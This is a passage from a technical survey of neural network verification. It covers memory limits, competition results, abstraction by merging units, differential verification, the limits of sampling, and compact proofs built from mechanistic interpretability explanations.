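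The second technique splits only the weights and reassembles each layer's weights just before they are needed. This leaves the bounds unchanged. It reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks, for example from 16.7 to 10.2 gigabytes.

That saving disappeared when the verifier also used branch and bound. The slopes of the lower lines (the α values of α-CROWN) then take up the most memory, because the verifier stores separate slopes for each case it is working on. For one network that reads handwritten digits, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Splitting the weights saved no memory and added about 4 megabytes of overhead. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name splitting the slopes as the next step but have not done it.

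A rough calculation shows how much memory CROWN would need for a large transformer. Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens and represents each by 10,000 numbers, so each layer has 10 million values. To express every value in one layer as a linear function of all the values in another, CROWN needs 10^14 coefficients. At four bytes each, they take up 400 terabytes for one pair of layers. Computing them in small batches would reduce the memory needed but take far more time.

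Another way to save memory is to verify the network in parts. Duong's *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* presents a tool that does this. The tool proves limits on one part's outputs, then assumes those limits when it verifies the next part. If the limits are too loose, it refines them and tries again. In a test with 7 networks and 140 properties, it verified nearly 7 times as many problems as the leading verifiers. Memory is therefore probably the easiest of the four obstacles to reduce with better engineering.

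### What verifiers have managed so far

Kaulen and colleagues report the results of the 2025 competition, which show the scale verifiers have reached. The table gives the results for α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | conditions on the advisories | 186 of 186 (139 proved, 47 broken) |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | same label if each number changes by up to 1/255 | 125 of 200 (all proved) |
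| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | same label after small changes | 129 of 200 (100 proved, 29 broken) |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 (17 proved, 1 broken) |

The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers. Their designers used fewer layers and attention heads and replaced one standard component with a simpler one, because normal versions would have been too hard to verify. The networks classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, far fewer than LipNeXt. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN left 75 of the 200 properties undecided after 100 seconds each. The next best tool, PyRAT, left 117.

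That share is not a fair estimate for ordinary images, because the designers had removed the images that a simple method could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. They also filtered the easy cases out of the CIFAR-100 set. Another tool, NNV, reported 190 proofs on that set, but 19 of them turned out to be wrong once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences when checking counterexamples.

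The 2026 competition used the same vision transformer benchmark. In the results of Ladner and colleagues, one tool reported proofs of many of the benchmark's properties in about one second each, and for at least 14 of these, no other tool gave an answer. This could be a large step forward, but the proofs that only one tool found have no independent confirmation. The benchmark is also poor at exposing false proofs because its designers removed most of the images with known counterexamples.

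### Why parameter count misleads

Size alone cannot explain why some networks are harder to verify than others. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 property and failed to settle more than a third of those for the transformers.

How hard a network is to verify depends partly on the property, the type of network and the number of inputs. Some of the VGG16 tasks are easier because they alter only a single pixel, which leaves most ReLUs in a fixed state. VGG16 also uses ReLUs and takes maximums, while attention multiplies values that both depend on the input and then applies a softmax, which is harder to enclose between straight lines. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five of the seven tools settled all 32 of its properties. With two inputs, a verifier can divide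 the input square into small pieces.

The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. Any property that holds for the original also holds for the new network, and vice versa, but the new network is harder to verify. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the problems in this benchmark, and no other tool settled more than 35%.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin showed that bound propagation can run on a network with a billion weights, but they measured its memory use, not whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything useful. A claim that a verifier "scales to a billion parameters" therefore means little without the number of layers, the input region, the property and the share of cases it settled.

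### Do SAT solvers show that hardness doesn't matter?

3-SAT is NP-complete too, yet engineers use SAT solvers every day to check computer chips and software, solving formulas with millions of variables. Worst-case hardness only means that some cases are hard, and the cases people care about often are not. The same may be true of verifying neural networks.

Some results support this view. The competition includes a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, encoded as ReLU networks in much the same way as above. Three tools solved all 100, and the other four solved between 10 and 59. So networks like those in the hardness proof are not hard for the best verifiers at this size, although ordinary SAT solvers also solve random formulas of this size easily. On ACAS Xu, where some of the original checks never finished, three tools now settle all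 186 cases.

Verifiers do less well on larger networks. The leading ones leave many properties of small transformers and mid-sized image classifiers undecided, even though each property concerns only one image and a barely visible change to it. Longer time limits would settle some of these properties, but in tests by Ren and colleagues, others were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

There is also reason to expect that the success of SAT solvers won't fully carry over to neural networks. In formulas from chip design, each clause involves only a few variables, so a solver can learn short rules that exclude many cases at once. In a typical network, whether a unit is active depends on the sum of many small contributions from all or many of the units in the previous layer. NeuralSAT, which learns such rules, proved only 67 of the vision transformer properties, compared with 125 for α,β-CROWN.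 Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics processors.

Trained networks may have structure that helps verification, and developers can encourage it. For example, networks trained with interval bounds are much easier to verify. Such training usually lowers accuracy, and nobody has shown that it works for a frontier model.

### Infeasible is not the same as impossible

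None of these obstacles proves that a particular frontier model cannot be verified. NP-completeness limits methods that must work for every network, but a developer needs a proof for only one. The limits on separate ReLU approximations rule out only one class of methods. Undecidability does not apply to a model with a fixed number of bits and a maximum text length, because a program could in principle run every prompt and stop. This is impractical with 10^5000 prompts, but it shows that the problem is the amount of computation required.

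Some properties of a frontier model are easy to prove for every prompt, such as the limits that the softmax places on its probabilities. If a short program deletes a certain word from every answer, a proof about that program is enough to show that users will never see the word. But no known method can feasibly prove, for all prompts, a property that depends on what the model has learned.

Some properties cannot be proved because they are false. People regularly find prompts that get past the safety training of deployed models. If a perfect verifier with unlimited time checked the claim that such a model never gives harmful instructions, it would return a counterexample.

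## How does a proof about a simplified model carry over to the original?

If a network is too large to verify, one can try to verify a simpler object instead, which researchers call an abstraction or a simplified model. It may be a smaller network, a set of linear formulas or anything else a verifier can handle. A proof about the abstraction is useful only if it implies the same property for the original network, which requires a proven link between the two.

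Let f be the original network and g the abstraction, and suppose the aim is to prove that f(x) ≤ c for every input x in a set X. Either of two conditions is enough:

- Over-approximation: for every x in X, g(x) ≥ f(x) and g(x) ≤ c.
- Bounded error: for every x in X, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e and g(x) ≤ c − e.

Under over-approximation, f never rises above g, and g never rises above c. (To prove a lower limit, g has to lie below f instead. If g returns a range of values for each input, the range has to contain f(x).) The proof for bounded error takes two lines:

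f(x) ≤ g(x) + e, because the outputs differ by at most e

g(x) + e ≤ (c − e) + e = c, because g satisfies the property with margin e

For a classifier, an error of e in each score can change the gap between two scores by 2e. The two networks are therefore certain to give the same class only where the winning class leads by more than 2e in g.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes two ways to allow for the error when the model represents a physical system under computer control. The first is to tighten the requirement by the size of the error, as above. The second is to build the error into the abstract model as uncertainty, which amounts to replacing g with g + e, an over-approximation of f.

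An input that breaks the property in g may still satisfy it in f, in which case it is a spurious counterexample. Running f on that input shows whether it is spurious. If the error is at most e, this check is unnecessary when g(x) exceeds c + e, because f(x) must then exceed c.

The same conditions apply to any abstraction, including an automaton extracted from a transformer or a model based on an explanation of how the network works.

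### Merging units

In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) merge neurons in a ReLU network to get a smaller network that over-approximates the original. If the smaller network is too coarse, a counterexample shows where to restore detail. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that this loop, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, is common in model checking, a method of verifying software and hardware.

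The method first sorts the hidden units into four classes, based on whether a unit's outgoing weights are all positive or all negative and whether raising its value always raises or always lowers the network's output. If a unit doesn't fit any class, the method replaces it with up to four copies and divides its outgoing weights among them. The network still computes the same function, but it can become four times as large.

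The second step merges pairs of units in the same layer and class. For each incoming connection, the merged unit gets the larger of the two weights if raising the units raises the output, and the smaller if it lowers the output. Each of its outgoing weights is the sum of the pair's corresponding weights. So a merge never lowers the network's output. Repeated merging leaves at most four units in each hidden layer.

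In the small network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), both units have an outgoing weight of 1 and raise the output, so they belong to the same class. Their incoming weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the larger of each pair is 1. The outgoing weights add up to 2, so the merged network is

g = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2)

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x1 + x2 is at least x1 − x2, so g is at least y.

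The third step is to verify g. Its maximum is 4, while the true maximum of y is 2. A proof that g is at most 4.5 also proves that y is at most 4.5. But if the claim is "at most 3", the verifier returns the counterexample (1, 1), where g equals 4, even though y never exceeds 3.

The fourth step tests this counterexample on the original network. At (1, 1), y is only 2, so the counterexample is spurious. If y had been above 3, the procedure would have stopped and reported a real violation.

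The fifth step splits a merged unit and returns to the verifier. Here, undoing the only merge restores the original network, and the verifier can then prove the claim case by case. In a larger network, each split restores only some of the detail. A split never raises g or brings it below the original. There are finitely many possible splits, so the loop finishes if the verifier always does.

The choice of what to split affects the number of rounds. In an example from Elboher and colleagues, three units have the values 1, 4 and 2 at a spurious counterexample, while the unit that replaced them has the value 4. For each original unit, they multiply the change in each incoming weight by the change in the unit's value and keep the largest product. The results are 9, 0 and 4, so they split off the first unit.

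One split may be enough to rule out a counterexample, even if the resulting network's output is still far from the original's. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) with an output limit of 5, the original network returns −6 at the input (3, 1), the merged network returns 6, and a partly split version returns 1. The partly split version's output is still 7 too high, but it is below the limit, which rules out this input as a counterexample.

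*Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds a second way to shrink a network, deleting units. It also warns that undoing merges and deletions without restriction may produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original.

### Negative inputs

The merge in the small network is valid only because x2 is never negative. If X instead consisted of the inputs with x2 = −1 and x1 between 0 and 1, g would be 0 on all of X. A verifier using g would then wrongly report that y never exceeds 0, although y is 2 at (1, −1).

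The merging rule takes the larger weight, which gives a larger product only if the number it multiplies is not negative. Elboher and colleagues rely on this condition in their example, where the inputs to the merged units are outputs of earlier ReLUs and so cannot be negative. In a ReLU network, only the first hidden layer needs special care.

Shifting the inputs solves the problem. For the full square from −1 to 1, let x1 = u − 1 and x2 = v − 1, so that u and v lie between 0 and 2. The two sums become u + v − 2 and u − v. Taking the larger of each pair of weights, and also the larger constant, gives

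g = 2·ReLU(u + v)

This is never below y in the square, so the merge is safe, but the resulting upper bound of 8 is much looser.

### What merging saved

Elboher and colleagues combined their method with the verifier Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 310 units, 300 of them hidden, and classification can increase the number of hidden units to 1,200. Each query had a time limit of 20 hours. The median times cover only the queries that both versions solved.

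| Queries | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time, alone | Median time, with merging | Average size of the final network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 about the aircraft networks' advisories | 35 | 58 | 63,671 seconds | 1,045 seconds | 385 units |
| 900 about robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 seconds | 0.026 seconds | 104 units |

On the robustness queries, the abstract networks were about a third of the original size and the typical query took a fraction of a second, but merging left 88 more queries unsolved. On the advisories, the final networks were larger than the originals but still much faster to verify. Elboher and colleagues suggest this is because many of the original units remained merged. Merging as far as possible almost always took less time than stopping once the network became too coarse, although they had expected the opposite.

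The best verifiers now settle every ACAS Xu property in the competition within two minutes. So the comparison with Marabou in 2019 shows that merging can help a slow verifier, but it doesn't show that merging would help today's best ones.

Merging is also hard to extend to transformers. The four classes depend on each unit affecting the output in a fixed direction. In attention, raising a value can increase the output for some inputs and reduce it for others, so many units would not fit any of the classes.

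### Intervals, equal units and similar units

An interval network avoids this classification by keeping a range of weights. In the small network, the merged unit computes ReLU(x1 + w·x2), where w can be any value between −1 and 1, and its outgoing weight is 2. At (1, −1), the sum inside the ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 4, which includes the true value of 2. The abstraction is valid for negative inputs and gives both lower and upper limits. However, the verifier has to handle uncertain weights, and the ranges widen from layer to layer.

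*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) also uses intervals. The verifier CORA computes bounds on every unit for a given input set, merges units with similar bounds and adds interval terms to cover the error from merging. At the next layer, the abstract network's outputs then contain the original's. The method also produces a proof that the abstract network over-approximates the original, so a bug in the merging step cannot invalidate the result undetected.

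Bisimulation merges units that are exactly interchangeable. Two units in the same layer are equivalent if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group of equivalent units in the layer before. Equivalent units always have equal values, so merging them leaves the network's output unchanged, and every property of the output holds for the simplified network exactly when it holds for the original. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2) becomes 2·ReLU(x1 + x2).

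Trained weights are rarely exactly equal, so in practice it is more useful to merge units that are approximately equal. If the second unit is ReLU(x1 + 0.98·x2) instead, and the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the two units differ by at most 0.02, so replacing both with the first changes the output by at most 0.02. The merged network's maximum is 4, so the original's is at most 4.02. In a deeper network, later layers can amplify the error, and the proof has to account for that.

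*DeepAbstract* (2020) clusters units whose values are very close on every input in a dataset. To merge two units, it keeps one as the representative, deletes the other's incoming weights and adds the other's outgoing weights to the representative's. This can find units that behave alike even though their weights are different, but those units may still differ on inputs outside the dataset.

Suppose x2 is 0 in every example of a dataset. The two units of the small network then have equal values on every example, so clustering again produces 2·ReLU(x1 + x2). This simplified network matches the original on the whole dataset, but its output is 2 too high at (1, 1) and 2 too low at (1, −1).

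For a proof to transfer, we also need to bound the gap between the clustered units over all of X. Here the gap is at most 2·|x2|. If X restricts x2 to between −0.05 and 0.05, the error is at most 0.1. With x1 at most 1, the merged network's output is at most 2.1, so the original's is at most 2.2. If x2 ranges from −1 to 1, the error can reach 2, and the same argument gives an upper bound of 6, which is looser than the bound of 4 from simple interval propagation.

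### Line segments in place of curves

Another kind of abstraction replaces a complicated function with straight pieces. The competition's LinearizeNN benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, concerns a controller that keeps an aircraft on a taxiway using camera images. Its designers approximated the controller with a set of linear formulas, one for each region of inputs, and gave each formula an error margin. The verifier has to prove that, for every x in the region,

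A·x + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + u

where A and b define the formula and l and u are the ends of the margin. Once the verifier has proved this for a region, a proof about the linear formula and its margin carries over to the network there.

In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. The margin in that problem was too small, so the designers would need to widen it or divide the region before relying on the linear model there. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, which makes the task easier. Two inputs describe the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two vary the output of an image generator that stands in for the camera. The proofs therefore apply to generated images, not to photographs of a real taxiway.

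Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, apply the idea to individual units within a network. They study Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each unit has its own curve, learned during training, instead of a ReLU. Existing verifiers cannot handle such curves directly, except by plain interval propagation. They therefore replace each curve with line segments, which can be written as a sum of ReLUs.

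More segments mean a smaller error. The curve t² between 0 and 1 differs from a single straight segment by up to 1/4, and from k equal segments by up to 1/(4k²), so five segments bring the error down to 0.01. Schwartz and colleagues prove that the error of the whole network is at most a weighted sum of the errors at its units:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ S_1·e_1 + … + S_n·e_n

Here e_i is the largest error at unit i, and S_i bounds how much an error there can affect the output. S_i is calculated from the steepest slopes of the curves and the absolute values of the weights. The bound doesn't account for errors that cancel each other, so it is often loose.

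More segments also give the solver more cases to check. Schwartz and colleagues therefore fix the total number of segments and work out which units need the most. They treat this as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit.

For a weather network with 22,200 parameters and inputs within 0.01 of a fixed point, the optimised division of segments gave an output range 0.511 wide, compared with 0.715 when every unit had five segments. The equal division did no better than plain interval propagation. In the same setting, the optimised division gave narrower ranges than the equal one on 10 of 13 networks, the same range on one and wider ranges on two. Total running times were roughly comparable, and the segments need to be calculated only once per network. On a fourteenth network, with 53,200 parameters, the solver reached its limit of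 1,000 seconds per problem in all but the easiest settings.

The experiments give a slightly weaker guarantee than the theorem. The program measured each curve at 1,000 points and left out the correction for what happens between them, because the correction was negligible in the cases Schwartz and colleagues checked by hand. With so many points on a curve of one variable, the missing error is probably tiny, but without the correction the result is an estimate from samples rather than a proof.

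### Proving that two networks are close

Developers often compress a network before using it, for example by rounding its weights or removing some of them (pruning). *DiffRNN* (2020) notes that they usually judge the compressed network by its average squared error on sample inputs, which cannot prove that it agrees with the original on all inputs.

Differential verification tries to prove that |f(x) − f′(x)| < e for every x in X, where f is the original network and f′ is the changed one. Bounding each network separately works badly. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports that two leading verifiers of the time struggled to prove even that two identical networks were the same. ReluDiff instead pairs each unit with its counterpart in the other network and propagates bounds on the difference between them.

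Suppose compression changes one weight in the small network, so that

y′ = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − 0.9·x2)

For inputs between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 4 for y and 0 to 3.9 for y′. Subtracting these ranges shows only that y − y′ lies between −3.9 and 4. Comparing each unit with its counterpart gives a much tighter bound. The first pair is identical, and the sums in the second pair differ by 0.1·x2. ReLU never increases a difference, so y and y′ differ by at most 0.1.

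Later tools refined the approach. *NeuroDiff* (2020) uses tighter bounds on the differences and reports speed-ups of many orders of magnitude. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) presents VeryDiff, which can check pruned networks that have had further training. On networks that read handwritten digits, tracking differences let VeryDiff prove that the networks' outputs were close over larger input regions, but it slowed down the check of whether both networks give the highest score to the same class.

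Encrypted computation is a practical example of why the error needs a proof. Homomorphic encryption lets a server run a network on data it cannot read, but the best schemes mainly support addition and multiplication, so developers replace each ReLU with a polynomial. A polynomial stays close to a ReLU only within a limited range. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026), a set of lecture slides, warns that sampling is not enough to choose this range, because legitimate inputs can still cause an overflow, after which the user cannot decrypt the answer. The slides present an alternative that computes guaranteed ranges, fits the polynomials to them and uses an extension of VeryDiff to bound the worst-case difference from the original network.

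### Smaller models that imitate larger ones

A proof about a small language model usually doesn't carry over to a frontier model from the same family, even if the small model was trained to imitate the large one (distillation). There is usually no reason for the small model's outputs to stay on one side of the large model's, so it is not an over-approximation. The developer also has no proven limit e on the difference between their outputs, only measurements on sample prompts.

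Differential verification offers little help. It works best when the units of the two networks correspond, as they do after rounding or pruning, but separately trained networks of different sizes have no natural pairing of units. Without that pairing, the verifier would have to bound a combined network that contains the whole frontier model, which is the calculation that using a small model was meant to avoid. Even for a rounded copy of a frontier model, the bound on the difference could become very loose over many layers.

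Sampling can still provide statistical evidence. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts independently from some distribution and the two models agree on all of them. If they disagree on a share p of prompts from this distribution, the probability of seeing no disagreement is

(1 − p)^10,000

For p = 0.03% this is about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the models disagree on less than about 0.03% of prompts from that distribution.

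That still allows up to 300 disagreements per million prompts, and the result does not limit how serious they are. Lowering the limit to one disagreement per million would take about 3 million agreeing prompts.

The result also applies only to the distribution the tester used, and people who try to make a model misbehave choose unusual prompts on purpose. Suppose the large model behaves differently only when a prompt contains one particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, five tokens chosen at random match that sequence with probability 1 in 10^25, so the tester's 10,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it.

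Sampling can mislead even on much smaller networks, as the competition showed. SobolBox, the entrant that relies on sampling, had 55 results in the main track that the organisers counted as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with seven for all the other tools together. When the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in counterexamples, SobolBox's count rose to 437.

For many properties, the proof about the small model also adds nothing to the statistical result. Suppose the small model provably never gives a particular forbidden answer. Then, with 95% confidence, the large model gives that answer on less than 0.03% of prompts from the distribution. But the tester had to run the large model on all 10,000 prompts to compare the two, and could have checked its answers for the forbidden one. Finding none would give the same 0.03% limit without the small model or the proof.

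## Can an explanation of how a network works shorten the proof?

An explanation can shorten a proof by replacing many cases with one argument. For the small network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the first proof that y is at most 2 went through four cases. But ReLU(z) is half of z + |z|, and half of |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so

y = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|)

With both inputs between −1 and 1, neither term exceeds 1, and y is at most 2.

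Trained weights rarely fit a formula exactly, so the proof has to allow for the difference. The compressed version of the small network differed from the original by at most 0.1, so the formula proves an upper bound of 2.1 for the original. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to trained transformers. The explanation comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. The proof uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

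Each proof has two parts. A program reads the network's weights and returns a number b. A written argument shows that, whatever the weights are, b is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves that its accuracy is at least b, and the number of steps in the run measures the length of the proof. If the explanation is wrong, b will be low, but the proof is still valid. A program that always returns 0 gives the shortest proof, and one that runs the network on every input gives the tightest bound.

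These proofs concern a share of the inputs. A bound of 95% allows errors on up to 5% of them.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLUs. There are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to run them all. On average the networks get 99.92% of them right.

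The team reverse-engineered one network and confirmed that the others work in the same way. Two circuits, meaning parts of the network with a particular job, do nearly all the work:

- The attention circuit sets how much weight each of the four numbers gets. A number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it.
- The copying circuit turns each number into scores for the 64 possible answers. It gives the highest score to the number itself, except for some numbers below about 7.

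For the input 10, 20, 30, 29, about 77% of the weight falls on 30 and 23% on 29, so the answer is 30. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The last number also slightly affects the scores without passing through attention.

Because attention computes a weighted average, the program in the "cubic" proof can consider the smaller numbers one at a time. To cover the input 10, 20, 30, 29, the program only has to show that the network answers 30 whenever the largest number is 30, the last is 29, and the rest of the input contains at most one other value, as in 10, 10, 30, 29 or 20, 20, 30, 29. The program therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, and assumes the worst order for each.

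The "sub-cubic" proofs also use what the team learned about attention. Numbers well below the largest get almost no weight, so the program assumes that the copying circuit performs as badly on all of them as on the worst one, rather than checking each. It also bounds the direct effect of the last number separately.

Bounding the parts of a sum separately can give a loose bound when they depend on the same number. Suppose one part equals t and the other equals −t + s, where t lies between 0 and 10 and s between −0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is never below −0.1, but their separate minimums, 0 and −10.1, add up to −10.1. To fix this, we can average the second part over s, which gives −t, and move this average into the first part. The two parts become 0 and s, and their minimums add up to −0.1.

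| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | about 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | about 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | about 2^21 | 0.349 |

The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof is only another 16 times shorter and loses another 25 points, which is not worthwhile with 64 possible numbers. The further reduction would matter more with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, where the number of combinations falls from 10^15 for three tokens to 10^10 for two.

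The team tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. Some proved an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. Shorter proofs generally needed more of the explanation and gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

### Errors without structure

The attention circuit amounts to a table with a score for every pair of numbers. One pattern, in which larger numbers score higher, accounts for nearly all of the table and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. A proof can therefore replace the table with this pattern and allow for a small error.

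But the table is a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out takes time. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid this by simplifying each matrix separately, which left a small remainder each time. Without knowing how the remainders combined, they had to assume that these reinforced one another as much as possible. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

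Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. If 100 errors are each either 0.01 or −0.01, they add up to 1 in the worst case, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are random. Proving a limit near 0.1 requires a reason why the positive and negative errors mostly cancel. They suspect that networks often have no short explanation of this kind that a person could understand.

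### Permutations and remainders

Later work applied compact proofs to networks with ReLUs. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, and every network got all of them right.

Their program uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. This network is so symmetric that running it once gives the margin by which the right answer outscores the others for every input. The program then bounds how far the trained network's scores can be from the idealised ones. Where the margin is larger than this bound, the trained network must be right too, by the same reasoning that extends a proof from any simplified model to its original.

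The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. For most of the others it proved nothing, so the average bound was 50.4%. It took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

On inspection, many of the networks without a useful bound did not follow the explanation. The team also tested an explanation from earlier research, which gave a bound of 0% for every network. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs a promising way to judge competing explanations, though Jaburi had also worked on the study of rearrangements. Wu and colleagues point out that an empty bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may compute a looser bound than necessary.

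Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had explained most of such networks but not what the layer of 512 ReLUs does. Yip and colleagues found that each ReLU contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, so that together they approximate an integral over φ from −π to π:

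∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

Each rectangle misses some of the area under the curve or covers too much, but the curve's slope is never more than 2, so a narrow rectangle can only have a small error. Adding up these limits takes one pass over the ReLUs, without running the network on any of the 3,481 inputs. In the network the team studied most closely, the proved error was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the true error was 3% to 5%. Much of the difference arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the team could not account for this cancellation efficiently. The bound also covers only this layer's error, so it does not prove that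 the network adds correctly.

### Language models

For each of these proofs, people had to study a particular task and write a program for it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models and outlines a way to automate the work. The method uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the values in many layers of a model with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active for any input.

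The proof would follow the crosscoder's description through the model and add up its errors. If layer l has a Lipschitz constant of K_l, then

error after layer l ≤ K_l · (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

If every layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound on the error after 20 layers is over 10,000. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds for a single layer of ReLU-like units but not for the whole model.

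Part of the new error comes from features that affect the same unit. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total. Training the crosscoder to concentrate on one feature per unit raised this share to 80% but increased its reconstruction error by 20%. This training makes each layer easier to bound but has not produced a proof for the whole model.

An explanation of a language model can also fail when the wording of the input changes slightly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which the most active features for a sentence describe growing a pathogen. After a synonym replaces one word, the most active features describe workplace culture. A filter based on these features would block the original sentence and let the new one through.

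The features come from replacement networks, which imitate one layer's values or calculations in a form that people can read. To check how closely a replacement matches its layer, Ladner and Althoff join the two into one network that outputs their difference. A verifier then bounds that difference over a region around a sentence and its paraphrases. On GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the proved bound was below 1 in an early layer, which is about as much as paraphrasing changes the model's own values there. The bound grew in later layers. The verifier's looseness can't fully explain this growth, because direct searches for inputs with large differences also found larger ones in later layers.

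Including the verifier's bounds in training reduced the proved bound on the difference by about 90% in the layer tested. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proved to stay in the top 20 under rewording. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

These proofs cover one layer at a time. The verifier could not propagate a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from the values that particular paraphrases produced there. Other paraphrases might produce values outside that region.

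Other recent work certifies separate parts of a transformer. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts a simplified version of each block and attaches a certificate to it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention that hold for all inputs near a given one, for example that the same positions keep the most weight.

### Circuits with a guarantee

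A verifier can also check the explanation itself. Interpretability researchers often claim that a small circuit is responsible for some behaviour. They test this by setting all other units to fixed values, such as zero or their average, and checking on sample inputs that the output barely changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with proofs of two properties:

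- **Input robustness:** for every input in a region, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's.
- **Patching robustness:** for a given input, the circuit's output stays within δ even when the units outside the circuit take any values that inputs from a region can produce.

The proof of input robustness feeds the same input to the network and the circuit, and α,β-CROWN bounds the difference between their outputs. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, putting it back if the verifier can no longer prove the property.

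They compared this with a sample-based version of the same search on four image networks. The components are single units in the digit network and image filters in the other three.

| Task | Average size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 / 2,971 seconds |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 / 612 seconds |
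| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 / 991 seconds |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 / 180 seconds |

All the proved circuits were robust, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Most of the sampled circuits failed on some input close to those used to find them. Proving patching robustness took about 3 to 90 minutes per circuit.

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit, but removing components one at a time may not find it. Hadad and colleagues show this with components whose outputs are combined by "exclusive or", which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the components return x2, x1 and x1, so the full network returns x2. Removing any one component changes the result for some input, but removing both copies of x1 leaves it unchanged because they cancel. Under certain conditions, proving input and patching robustness together guarantees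 that no group of components can be removed from the final circuit, though a different circuit might still be smaller.

These proofs don't yet make verification easier, because every check includes the full network. But once a circuit is certified, it is a simplified model with a known error δ, and one could prove other properties of the network in that region by checking only the circuit. Certification still depends on existing verifiers, which cannot handle frontier models.

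### Estimates instead of proofs

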